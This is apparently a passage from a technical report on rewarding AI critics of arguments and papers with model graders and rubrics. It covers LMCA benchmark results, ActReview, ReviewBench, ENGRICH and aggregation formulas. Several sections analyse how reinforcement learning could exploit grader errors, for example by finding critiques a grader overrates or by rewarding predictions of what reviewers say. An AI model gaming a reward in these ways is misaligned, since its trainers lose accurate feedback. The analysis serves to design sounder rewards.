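Three out of 52 is a small proportion, but differences of up to 0.3 still matter in a reward. Cooper and colleagues found that strength is hardest to rate between about 0.2 and 0.8. When two raters differed by less than 0.3 in this range, they sometimes discussed the difference and found no concrete reason for it. Near the ends of the scale, even the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually had a reason. Expert ratings are therefore good evidence of whether a grader can recognise a worthless or decisive critique, but weaker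 evidence of whether it can choose between two middling ones, which are what a partly trained critic is likely to produce most of the time.

### Model graders compared with a second expert

Outside the rating test, the best comparison uses the critiques that Cooper and one other expert both rated. It shows whether the other expert's ratings or GPT-5's are closer to Cooper's first ratings.

| Second expert | Critiques | Second expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
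|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's loss was 28% to 50% larger than the second expert's. Since Cooper later corrected some of her first ratings, the experts probably agree more closely than these figures show. Cooper and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the top models were beginning to approach expert performance but had not reached it.

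Other models were much further away, with losses across almost the whole dataset of 0.222 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.365 for GPT-4o and 0.433 for GPT-4.1 nano. Training needs many grades, so trainers often choose a cheap grader. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, in their medical and science experiments. Figures for the best available model are therefore a poor guide to a training run that uses a model of that size.

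### Size of the error and order of the critiques

The weighted loss penalizes a grader for being too generous or too strict, even if it puts critiques in the right order. The average overall score in the dataset is only a little above 0.3. A model that rates most critiques as decent will have a large loss for that reason alone, while a model that cannot follow the arguments can keep its loss down by giving every critique a low score. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few of the leading models had lower squared error on the overall score than a rule that gives every critique the dataset's average.

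In the GRPO training loop, the grader needs to tell the better critiques of a position from the worse ones. Its generosity hardly matters, because if it adds 0.2 to every critique's score in a group, the group mean also rises by 0.2 and every advantage stays the same.

A second measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, tests this more directly. It compares the model's ranking of two critiques of the same position with the expert's. A correct order gets no penalty, a wrong order gets a penalty equal to the difference between the expert's two overall scores, and a tie gets half of that. If the expert gave the critiques 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty for a wrong order is only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert might easily have ranked them the other way round. The measure averages the penalties over the pairs for each position, and then over positions.

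On 856 pairs of critiques, random ordering had an average error of 0.173, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o, 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.083 for o3-pro and 0.080 for GPT-5. Random ordering's error should be about half the average difference between the critiques, so always choosing the wrong order would give an error of about 0.346. GPT-5's error is roughly 23% of that, so it got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong when each is weighted by the size of the difference.

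The two measures can rank graders quite differently:

| Model | Ranking error | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |
| Random ordering | 0.173 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered the critiques fairly well and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ordered them no better than chance, yet Flash-Lite had a slightly lower weighted loss. A trainer who chose between the two by weighted loss would pick Flash-Lite, whose scores contain almost no information for GRPO.

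### What extra thinking added

Many recent models can "think", meaning they write a long chain of reasoning before answering. They were trained with rewards for such reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without thinking. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The largest change in either direction was 0.015, within the margin of error. Thinking lowered the error from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and raised it from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4.

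All the models, including those without thinking, had been told to work step by step before giving a score. The result therefore shows that the extra thinking added little to a shorter written analysis, not that graders do equally well with no analysis. Cooper and colleagues believe that longer reasoning can help. Their best guess is that the models had learned to think mainly about mathematics and code, and that this did not carry over to philosophical arguments. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may have learned to use the extra reasoning better.

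A grader can write a plausible analysis of a critique and still misjudge it, as Claude Opus 4 does with the critique that finds an "ought" in Aunt Dahlia's first premise. The critique fails because the premise describes a belief and is grammatically a descriptive statement. Opus 4 notes both facts about the premise, but then claims that the belief's content introduces an "ought" anyway and calls this a well-known fallacy. It gives the critique 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall, while no expert went above 0.05.

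Opus 4 agreed with all three experts on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, and went wrong only in judging whether the objection works. Its loss on this critique is about 0.7 against each expert. It could have scored the sound critique, about the second premise, at most 0.1 higher than this one, so if both had appeared in a training group of otherwise weak critiques, training would have reinforced both.

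This was one of the model's largest mistakes in the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues describe it as a fairly typical kind of mistake, because the model reached a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. They found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt makes a model reason more thoroughly and prevents some but not all of these mistakes.

### Newer models and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

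LMCA has grown since these tests. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so more than half of the critiques still have a single rating.

The main LMCA score is now the correlation with the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100, rather than a loss. This solves the problem with generous graders, because adding the same amount to every score does not change a correlation. But a correlation over the whole dataset also gives a grader credit for telling a good critique of one position from a bad critique of another. GRPO never compares critiques of different positions, so a trainer would still want to know the ranking error within each position.

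Epoch AI reports an estimated ceiling of around 85, based on how closely the experts agree with each other. A grader that rated every critique perfectly would still score below 100, because the experts' averages contain mistakes that it would not make. If those mistakes are random, a ceiling of 0.85 means they account for about 28% of the variation in the experts' averages (1 − 0.85²). The correlation between a grader's scores and the true quality of the critiques would then be its LMCA score divided by 85, so a score of 68 would mean a correlation of 0.80. This estimate is too high if the grader shares the experts' mistakes.

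The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, which makes up 60% of the index, with two benchmarks that don't involve judging critiques. ACCoRD (20%) tests whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench (20%) has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, on which random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI.

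In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 ± 2.1 on the index, the highest of the models tested. The index's estimated ceiling is about 91. Because 73.6 is an index score, it shouldn't be compared with 85, but it does imply a minimum LMCA score. Perfect results on the other two benchmarks would contribute 40 points, so at least 33.6 points must come from LMCA, which requires an LMCA score of at least 56. The model's actual LMCA score is probably higher, since Cooper and colleagues report that even the best models are well below the ceiling on ACCoRD. They report the same for LMCA.

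Index scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the best models will begin to reach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. The benchmark would then no longer show whether one grader was better than another, unless the experts rated more carefully.

The strongest general model is not always the best grader of critiques, so trainers should test candidate graders on critiques. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each led their own company's models on many other benchmarks, but another model from the same company did better on the index.

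### Grading a new critique with rated examples

So far the critiques have all been ones that experts had already rated. A critic in training writes new ones, and nobody can wait for an expert to rate each of them. Cooper and colleagues describe a way of using the old ratings to grade new critiques:

1. Take a position that already has some rated critiques, for example three.
2. Ask model A to write a fourth.
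3. Give model B the rubric, the position, and the three existing critiques with their expert ratings.
4. Ask model B to rate the fourth critique.

The examples show model B how the experts interpreted this position and how strict they were. They can also reveal the answer to a difficult question, such as which of Aunt Dahlia's premises contains the "ought", just as an instance-specific rubric can. They help less with a new critique that makes an objection unlike any in the examples.

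Cooper and colleagues say the resulting ratings are fairly accurate but give no figure. They propose using the method to test how well model A argues, and hope to add such a test to the index, which currently measures only how well models judge.

The same procedure could supply a training reward, with the critic as model A and the grader as model B. There seems to be no published case of this, or of any other use of the LMCA ratings as a reward. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since the dataset is available on request and AI companies do not publish all their training methods. One obstacle would be the small number of positions. LMCA has 560, while Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 prompts in each of two fields. Any positions used for training could also no longer serve as a clean test.

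Researchers outside the project have used LMCA to check for side effects of other training. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained open models to avoid risky gambles and tested whether this harmed their judgement of arguments. Before the training, Gemma-4-12B had an average rating error of 0.355 on 747 critiques, and Gemma-4-31B had 0.318. None of the twelve versions of the risk-aversion training measurably changed either model's error.

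In a control experiment, Dhoot and colleagues trained the models to adopt an unrelated persona, and the errors rose to 0.378 and 0.347. The change is small, but it suggests that a trainer should test a grader again after any further training, even training unrelated to grading. The original errors also help show what a mid-sized open model can do. They are closer to the 2025 results for GPT-4o than to those for GPT-5, although the sets of critiques were different.

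### Why a good score may not carry over to training

Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model grader could get good but meaningless results on LMCA by picking up on signs of who wrote each critique. About half of the critiques in the 2025 version came from language models, and these were disproportionately weak. The long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong and had a distinct style. Knowing the source could also have influenced the raters. The rating software hid it, except for some early ratings, but raters could often tell when a language model had written a critique.

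A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of the critiques come from people and have scores that average 0.45, the other half come from models and average 0.15, and the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.30. A grader that recognises the source and gives every critique its group's average would have a correlation of 0.5 with the experts, and so an LMCA score of 50, without considering any arguments. In a training run, where one model writes all the critiques, the same grader would give them all the same score.

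The researchers made some of the model-written critiques harder to judge. They generated many critiques, had their best model graders rate them all, and picked ones on which the graders disagreed. They also added some that the graders rated highly, including some that did not deserve the high rating.

They could therefore find undeserved high ratings just by generating many critiques and looking at the highest-rated ones. Reinforcement learning performs a similar search thousands of times. In a fixed dataset, a mistake like Opus 4's rating of the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise affects one result among hundreds. A critic that came across the same mistake during training would get a high reward and then produce more critiques of that kind. The grader's accuracy on the critiques it grades in training could fall even though its score on LMCA stayed the same.

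## Writing a rubric for one particular argument or paper

An instance-specific item could have shown Opus 4 where the "ought" enters Aunt Dahlia's argument. But somebody has to write such items for every position, and a training run may need thousands of positions. In practice, language models write these rubrics too, and the quality of the items depends on the material the models are given.

One of the examples in *ActReview* shows why a general rubric is not enough. It concerns a paper that proposes a geometric framework for point clouds (sets of points in space, such as a laser scan of a chair). The paper's experiment on simple artificial shapes has no numerical results, only a qualitative evaluation. Suppose a trainer uses the item "recommends additional experiments" for all papers, and four critiques of this one ask for different things:

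- numerical results for shapes whose curvature varies in a controlled way
- a test on scans with noise and missing points
- an ablation, which removes one component of a method to see what it contributes
- a comparison with standard classification methods

All four meet the item. According to *ActReview*'s rubric for this paper, the first two requests address real gaps and the other two are stock complaints that do not fit it. If the critiques are otherwise equal, they get the same score and give GRPO no training signal. Changing the item to "recommends the experiment that matters most" would not help much, because the grader would have to know which experiment that is.

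The general item also rewards the sentence "further experiments would strengthen the paper", which a critic can write without reading the paper. Language models already tend to write like this. *REVIEWGROUNDER* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives "add experiments on more data sets" as an example of the template-like criticism in their reviews.

### Items from human reviews

Li, Lu and colleagues wrote paper-specific rubrics for a benchmark called ReviewBench. It covers about 1,300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, each with at least three complete human reviews. The procedure has three steps:

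1. A DeepSeek model merges the human reviews of a paper into one reference review.
2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, receives the text of the paper, the reference review and eight general rubrics.
3. It turns each general rubric into a short checklist for this paper, which may name the paper's key claims, its main results or the most relevant earlier work.

Seven of the general rubrics describe merits: an accurate account of the contribution, interpretation of the results, comparison with other work, criticism backed by evidence, clear criticism, complete coverage and a constructive tone. The eighth is for false or contradictory claims. The researchers took these from the reviewer guidelines of three conferences and refined them with feedback from experts.

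The model uses the reference review to decide which issues the checklists should cover. It is not supposed to take its wording from the review, and every item has to be based on something in the paper that a grader can check. The model can therefore drop a reviewer's complaint that the paper contradicts, but only if it detects the contradiction. The expert feedback on the eight general rubrics does not show how often it does.

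GPT-OSS-120B also grades the reviews, with access to the paper. It gives each merit 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of 14, and subtracts up to 2 points for false claims. A constructive tone can therefore earn as many points as criticism backed by evidence.

Li, Lu and colleagues use these rubrics to evaluate reviews, not to train a critic. They give their own reviewing system the eight general rubrics but not the checklists for the paper it is reviewing. Someone training a critic could use the same three steps to produce rewards, though probably with different weights.

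### Items from reviews, rebuttals and failed attempts

*ActReview* uses its rubrics for training. Some conferences publish reviews together with the authors' replies, called rebuttals. From 15,819 papers, the project collected about 40,000 pairs, each consisting of one reviewer's complaint and the rebuttal passage that answers it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then rewrote each pair as the comment that a more helpful reviewer might have made. For example, a reviewer may call the ablations insufficient without saying which components to remove. If the authors respond with a particular ablation, the rewritten comment can ask for that one. Each rewritten comment diagnoses a problem and suggests what to change, where, how and why. It must not mention the rebuttal.

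Nine tenths of the rewritten comments served as examples for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good outputs. For each of the remaining tenth, roughly 4,000 comments, GPT-5.4 wrote a rubric. It worked from four kinds of material:

- the type of weakness, the reviewer's original complaint and excerpts from the paper
- a reference comment
- a second reference comment, written by GPT-5.4
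- several outputs from the fine-tuned critic, sampled with different amounts of randomness

*ActReview* describes the first reference comment as human-written in one place and as "human-written or reference-style enhanced" in another, so the comment may often be GPT-5.4's rewording of a human reviewer's complaint.

The most unusual input to GPT-5.4 is the critic's own outputs. They reveal the mistakes this critic makes, such as repeating one complaint in different words, so the rubric can include items against them. The rubric stays fixed throughout training, whereas some other methods rewrite it as the critic changes.

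The finished rubric has hard constraints, which reduce the reward to zero if the critic breaks them, and soft requirements, whose weights add up to 1. The rubric for the diagnosis of the point-cloud paper is roughly as follows.

| Type | What the critique should do |
|---|---|
| Soft | Point out that the experiment on artificial shapes has no numerical measures |
| Soft | Point out that nothing shows how the proposed metric responds to controlled changes in curvature or sharpness |
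| Soft | Point out that there is no test with realistic defects, such as noise, hidden or missing points, and outliers |
| Soft | Refer to the paper's actual subject, a statistical and geometric framework for point clouds |
| Soft | Avoid stock complaints about classification baselines or ablations that the paper gives no reason for |
| Soft | Raise distinct problems instead of rewording one |
| Hard | Consist of numbered claims, or the word "None" |
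| Hard | Not mention the rebuttal or anything after submission |
| Hard | Not bring in tasks, datasets or baselines that the paper does not support |

*ActReview* prints this example without the weights, next to a generic rubric for comparison. The generic rubric checks whether the critique shows that the experiments are limited, mentions more quantitative results or broader validation, and notes that further experiments or comparisons would help. One sentence could meet all three criteria: "The evaluation is limited and would benefit from more quantitative results and additional benchmarks." On the specific rubric, this sentence would earn little or nothing for the first three items.

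A separate rubric covers the suggestion for revising the paper. The suggestion must include a controlled experiment that varies curvature or sharp edges, at least one suitable measure (such as reconstruction error), a specific place in the paper for the results, and an explanation of what they would reveal. This rubric is much harder to satisfy with a stock phrase. However, a critic who proposes a different, equally good experiment loses points, and *ActReview* acknowledges that a rebuttal may show only one of several valid ways to fix a problem.

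The specific items matter all the more because the grader isn't given the paper. The published scoring prompt gives GPT-5.4 the type of task, one requirement and the critic's output. GPT-5.4 can recognise when the critic points out the missing curvature test because the requirement describes it. If the critic raises a different problem, the grader can't check it against the paper.

Human annotators audited 500 of the rewritten comments and judged 84.8% acceptable. Cohen's kappa between annotators was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

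| Criterion | Comments that passed |
|---|---|
| Keeps the reviewer's concern | 93.2% |
| Suggests a revision that the rebuttal supports | 86.4% |
| Names a plausible place in the paper | 88.0% |
| Does not reveal the rebuttal | 97.6% |

These figures describe the comments that went into the rubrics, not the rubrics themselves. The criteria also measure whether GPT-5.4 was faithful to the reviewer and the authors, so a comment could pass all four even if the reviewer had misread the paper.

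### Key points learned from human critiques

Both methods need human reviews of every paper. In *ENGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the rubric items for cases that no human had criticised. Their critiques are simpler. Each one compares two answers to the same question and ends with a verdict on which is better.

All 60,000 of these comparisons had a label for the preferred answer, but only 12,000 had human critiques. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the critiques into lists of key points. The rubric writer, a much smaller model, then learned to produce these lists from the question and the two answers alone.

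Its prompt asks for one to five "decisive" points. Each must make a specific claim about one of the answers and include evidence that a grader can check. For example, a point might be that the second answer gives 3009.6 as the product of 50, 4.18 and 12, when the correct result is 2508. A grader can confirm this by doing the multiplication, but most complaints about research papers can't be checked from their own content.

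A second model, the verifier, compares a critique with each key point. It labels the point a match if the critique covers it fully and correctly, missing if the critique leaves out all or part of it, and incorrect if the critique contradicts it. With *m* matches, *u* missing points and *e* incorrect ones, the critique's score is

$$\text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If a critique matches three points, misses one and contradicts one, it scores 6/9, or about 0.67. It receives credit for this score only if it also chooses the right answer. Anything in the critique beyond the key points, including original insights and mistakes, doesn't affect the score.

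The rubric writer keeps learning while the main model trains. It writes several rubrics for the same comparison, and the verifier uses each one to score the same eight critiques. A rubric gets a higher reward if its scores rank critiques with the right answer above those with the wrong one. When a human critique is available, the rubric should also rank critiques with equally good choices in the same order as a ranking based on the human's key points.

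This extra step seems to matter more than the human critiques on their own. The table shows the main model's average score on seven benchmarks that test whether it picks the better answer.

| Training | Gemma3-12B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong labels only, no rubrics | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| Rubric writer learns from human critiques, then stops | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| Rubric writer keeps learning | 70.3 | 69.2 |

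A rubric writer that had only learned to imitate human key points was hardly better than no rubric at all.

Li, Wang and colleagues measured the quality of the key points directly by having GPT-5.5 check the points written for each of 200 questions. A rubric passed only if every point was correct. The pass rate rose with the number of human critiques used in training, and rose again when the rubric writer kept learning. The test does not measure omissions, so a rubric with one correct but trivial point would pass.

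A trainer can rank critiques by whether they led to the right choice only if there is a right choice. Critiques of a single argument don't lead to one, so the trainer would need another ranking. Expert ratings like those in LMCA could provide it. The trainer would reward a rubric for ranking a position's critiques in the same order as the experts did. LMCA's 560 positions would be a much smaller training set than the 12,000 human critiques here.

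### Items from the paper itself

If a paper has no reviews, a model can still extract rubric items from its text. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) does this for research plans. A model extracts the research goal and a rubric for it from a published paper. The model being trained sees only the goal and writes a plan to achieve it. A frozen copy of that model then grades the plan with the rubric. Experts approved 84% of the extracted rubrics.

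This works because the paper contains much of the answer. The research it reports had the same goal and constraints, so the choices made in that research show what a good plan should take into account. The grader can therefore have information that the model it is grading lacks, even though both started as the same model.

A paper rarely states what is wrong with it. It may list some limitations, but most of those are already taken into account. To write rubric items about other flaws, a model would first have to find them, which is the skill the critic is supposed to learn. A much stronger model might still write useful items for a weaker critic, as stronger models did for medical answers in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, even without reference answers.

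The same goes for philosophical arguments, which rarely come with reviews or rebuttals. A strong model could probably find the "ought" in Aunt Dahlia's second premise and write a good rubric item about it. But a model that made Opus 4's mistake would write an item about the first premise, and the grader would judge every critique in the group against the wrong answer.

### Real flaws and reviewers' mistakes

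When a rubric item comes from a review, the fact that a reviewer raised the problem is good evidence that it exists, but not proof. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer to be correct. If a rubric had five items that reliable, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 33%.

A made-up example shows how this can affect the reward. A study reports that pupils who used a tutoring app got better exam marks than pupils who did not. The reviewers object that the study does not report the pupils' earlier marks, covers only three schools, and does not follow the pupils after the end of term. The first objection is wrong, because the earlier marks are in an appendix. Half of the exam questions came from the app's practice set, which is a much worse problem, but no reviewer notices it.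 A model turns the reviews into a rubric, and the critic writes four critiques.

| Critique | No earlier marks (0.5) | Three schools (0.3) | No follow-up (0.2) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App users had already practised half the exam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.24 |
| The paper omits earlier marks | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.14 |
| The paper covers only three schools | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.41 |
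| All three of the reviewers' objections | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +1.51 |

The only critique that undermines the study gets the lowest score, while a critique making a single false claim gets a positive advantage. Over thousands of papers, a reward like this trains the critic to predict what reviewers will say. Those predictions are often close to good criticism because reviewers are usually right, but the critic has no incentive to find what reviewers tend to overlook.

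Something similar happens in *ActReview*'s automatic evaluation, though not in its reward. In one example, the reference comment on a paper about detecting hate speech with language models makes a single claim, that the paper tests only two models on three datasets. GPT-5.1 made three claims, including that the paper does not compare its prompts with strong systems trained for the task. *ActReview* calls these claims valid and grounded in the paper, but still treats the example as over-generation. Its metrics match each reference claim with at most one of the critic's claims and count the rest as excess.

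Mistaken items are the easier of the two problems to fix, because the rubric writer can check a complaint against the paper. But many complaints are about something missing, and checking those requires the whole paper. ReviewBench gives its rubric writer the paper's text. *ActReview*'s rubric writer gets only retrieved excerpts. By default, the project gives its critic in training two paragraph-length excerpts for a diagnosis and five for a suggestion. In a sample of 200, human annotators judged the excerpts sufficient for the task for about 83% of diagnoses and 81% of suggestions.

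A separate test in *ActReview* shows how much the whole paper can matter. It measured whether the critic would answer "None" when asked about a weakness the paper did not have. A paper may have a weakness that no reviewer mentioned, so GPT-5.4 first searched each full paper. One paper claimed that its algorithm was efficient and gave the supporting analysis in two appendices. A rubric writer who saw only the claim might well have written an item saying that the analysis was missing.

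Rebuttals could also help to identify mistaken complaints. If authors reply "this is in Appendix D", the reviewer may have been wrong, whereas authors who run a requested experiment have at least conceded that it was worth running. *ActReview* partly uses rebuttals this way for its test set, where human annotators kept 1,000 of 2,000 candidates and required, among other things, that the authors' reply contain a concrete revision. For the training data, GPT-5.4 uses the rebuttal to work out how the authors could address the complaint, but its prompt has no instruction to discard complaints that the authors refuted. Filtering by rebuttal would still be imperfect, because authors want their papers accepted and may agree to revisions they consider pointless.

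Valid flaws that no reviewer raised are harder to deal with. A trainer could add an open item, such as "makes another objection that is correct and at least as serious as those listed". The critique about the practised exam questions would then earn credit if the grader could read the paper and recognise the problem. But the grader would again have to judge an unfamiliar objection without help, which the specific rubric was meant to avoid. The more weight the open item has, the more the reward depends on the grader's own judgement.

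### Weights and importance

An item can describe a real flaw and still have the wrong weight. ReviewBench gives all seven merits the same weight, and Li, Wang and colleagues do the same with key points. Under their method, a critique that covers three minor points but misses the decisive one scores 0.86, while one that covers only the decisive point scores 0.40. The method relies on the rubric writer to leave minor points out. Its training encourages this to some extent, because points that appear equally often in good and bad critiques do not help to rank them.

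*ActReview* has explicit weights, but the only instruction its prompt gives GPT-5.4 about them is to make them add up to 1, with no definition of what a weight should measure. The suggested requirements range from a correct diagnosis to complete required fields, so the weight on an item about a flaw depends partly on how much weight GPT-5.4 gives to presentation.

The critic in *ActReview* also never has to decide which problem is most important, because its prompt names one of 17 types of weakness to look for, from unsupported claims to badly formatted figures. Each rubric has a total weight of 1, so a perfect diagnosis of a formatting problem gets the same score as a perfect diagnosis of a false central claim. The test set covers only weaknesses that authors can address in a rebuttal, which excludes some of the most damaging criticisms, such as irreparable flaws in the method and deep conceptual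 disagreements.

For arguments, a natural weight would be the product of centrality and strength. Based on the experts' average product, the objection that approval voting still requires strategic thinking would get a weight of about 0.29 for the original position. For the shortened version, the weight would be about 0.7 if the average strength stayed the same. The trainer therefore couldn't copy the weight from one version to the other, even though the objection is identical.

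These weights would also show whether a flaw is real, since an objection that fails has a strength near 0 and would drop out of the rubric. The main obstacle is the expert time required. At the pace of LMCA's raters, experts would need about 1,700 to 5,000 hours to rate five objections to each of 4,000 positions once.

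## Turning item verdicts into a single reward

Even with sound items and sensible weights, a trainer needs a rule for combining the verdicts, because GRPO works with one number per critique. The standard rule is a weighted share. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of item *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 when the critique meets the item and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues use this formula in one version of their method. Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. They phrase items about errors, which they call pitfalls, so that avoiding the error earns the points. A model labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers convert these labels to hand-picked weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. These weights imply trade-offs, such as one essential item counting as much as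 an important item and an optional one together.

A common variant gives pitfalls negative weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, subtracts the weight of each pitfall committed from the points earned, divides by the total positive weight, and sets negative results to 0. The table compares the two formulas on a made-up rubric with one essential item (weight 1.0), one important item (0.7) and one pitfall for making a false claim (0.9).

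| Critique | Points for avoiding the pitfall | Pitfall subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the essential item, no false claim | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Meets the essential item, makes a false claim | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Meets neither item, no false claim | 0.35 | 0 |
| Meets neither item, makes a false claim | 0 | 0 (−0.53 before the cut-off) |

In GRPO, the two formulas differ in effect only because of the cut-off at 0. Apart from that, both are linear in the points earned minus the weight of the pitfalls committed for a given rubric, and shifting or scaling all the scores in a group equally doesn't change the advantages. The cut-off gives the last two critiques the same score, so a critic that can't yet meet any positive item earns no more reward by avoiding false claims. A trainer can avoid this by keeping negative scores.

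Rao and Callison-Burch applied their framework to critiques, but not as a training reward. They had a small model review ten papers and graded the reviews on ten items, including a penalty for misrepresenting the paper. Another model then used the failed items to rewrite the reviewer's instructions, and the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. Their reinforcement learning experiment was on instruction following.

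### Adding up items or asking for one score

The weighted share is an example of explicit aggregation, in which the grader judges each item separately and a formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the grader sees the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and returns a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues tried both with the same kind of rubric, with implicit ratings from 1 to 10.

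The implicit version did best overall, but its gains on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond were measured against a grader with no rubric, so they do not show how far it outperformed explicit aggregation. Both the implicit and explicit versions improved on the starting model and on the developer's instruction-tuned version of it. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret.

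Implicit aggregation also takes less compute. With 7 to 20 items and 16 responses per prompt, explicit aggregation needs 112 to 320 verdicts, while implicit aggregation needs 16 ratings. But 16 responses can't all get different ratings on a ten-point scale, so some of them will tie.

Rao and Callison-Burch prefer separate verdicts because a grader that considers several qualities at once tends to let one affect its judgement of another. Separate verdicts also let a trainer find the items the grader judges unreliably. For example, the component scores showed where Opus 4 went wrong on Aunt Dahlia's first premise, which a single rating of 9 out of 10 would have hidden.

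Implicit aggregation is attractive for critiques mainly because a grader can notice when a true, clear objection doesn't matter. A trainer could give the grader the same instruction LMCA's raters follow for the overall score, which is to start from centrality times strength and adjust, but the result would depend on how well the grader followed it.

### A true nitpick and a flawed objection

A constructed example shows how a plain sum can fail. Suppose someone argues that a city should make its 40 bus routes free because this would take enough cars off the road to end rush-hour jams. One critique points out that the city has 41 bus routes. Another objects that most new passengers would be people who now walk or cycle, so traffic would hardly change. The second critique raises a serious objection, but it is slightly vague, gets a figure wrong and includes some padding.

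| Score | Nitpick | Serious objection |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 0.05 | 1 |
| Strength | 1 | 0.6 |
| Correctness | 1 | 0.7 |
| Clarity | 1 | 0.8 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Equal-weight average, dead weight reversed** | **0.81** | **0.80** |
| **Centrality × strength** | **0.05** | **0.60** |

The averages differ by only 0.01, but in a group of just these two critiques, GRPO would give the nitpick an advantage of +1 and the objection −1. Using the product instead of the average would reverse the signs.

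More weight on centrality would fix this example, but no set of weights works in general. Consider three critiques:

- a failed attack on a central claim (centrality 1, strength 0)
- a perfect refutation of an irrelevant claim (centrality 0, strength 1)
- a half-successful attack on a moderately important claim (0.5 for both)

Suppose three critiques score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) on centrality and strength. Only the third does any damage to the position. A weighted sum, with weight *a* on centrality and *b* on strength, gives them rewards of *a*, *b* and (*a* + *b*)/2. The third reward is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. Multiplying the two scores instead gives 0, 0 and 0.25, which ranks the third critique first.

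The reward in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* averages six scores, only one of which is for importance. The critique about the 41st bus route is specific, faithful to the facts and easy to act on, so it could do well on several of the other five.

### Multiplying the scores

Centrality times strength handles the nitpick well, but ignores errors, vagueness and padding. Multiplying all five scores, again with dead weight reversed, would lower the serious objection from 0.60 to 0.30. That seems harsh, since Cooper and colleagues suggest that bad writing and errors might lower even a perfect refutation only to about 0.5. A trainer could follow their rubric more closely with

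$$r = \text{centrality} \times \text{strength} \times \frac{1 + q}{2}$$

where *q* is the average of correctness, clarity and reversed dead weight. Poor writing and errors could then cost a critique at most half its reward. The serious objection would score 0.54 and the nitpick 0.05. This formula is only an illustration, and there seems to be no published training run that used even the simple product as a reward for critiques.

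Early in training, multiplying item scores can make weak objections indistinguishable. A weak critic may write eight objections to a position, all of which fail and so score 0. An average would still distinguish between them, but mainly by how clear and concise they were. That would help only if clearer bad objections are a step towards good ones.

A product also depends heavily on each factor. If the grader wrongly gives a decisive objection a strength of 0, the product is 0 regardless of the other scores.

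### Hard constraints

A trainer can also keep the sum but set the reward to zero when a critique breaks a rule. *ActReview* is the clearest example for critiques. Code checks the format requirements, and GPT-5.4 checks the requirements that involve meaning.

A well-formatted nitpick could satisfy every hard constraint in the rubric for the point-cloud paper. *ActReview* compares complete rewards, so its results don't show how much the hard constraints contribute.

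*ENGRICH* gives a critique credit only if it chooses the right answer. This rule constrains the critique's substance, but it works only where the trainer knows which answer is right.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, make the constraint depend on the rubric items themselves. They trained a model to answer questions about images, and worried that good scores on minor items could offset failures on essential ones. Their reward is therefore zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential item, or gets less than full marks on two or more of them. Otherwise it is the weighted sum of all the item scores. Across 15 benchmarks, training with their complete method gave scores 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training only on checkable final answers. That gain reflects several changes at once, and the experiments did not involve critiques.

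If centrality and strength were the essential items for the two bus critiques, this rule would give the nitpick zero and leave the serious objection at 0.80. But it would be too strict for many other critiques. The dataset's critique of approval voting would get zero from all four experts' ratings, because two rated its centrality below 0.5 and the other two gave it partial marks for both centrality and strength. The average overall score in LMCA is only a little above 0.3, so the rule would probably give most critiques zero.

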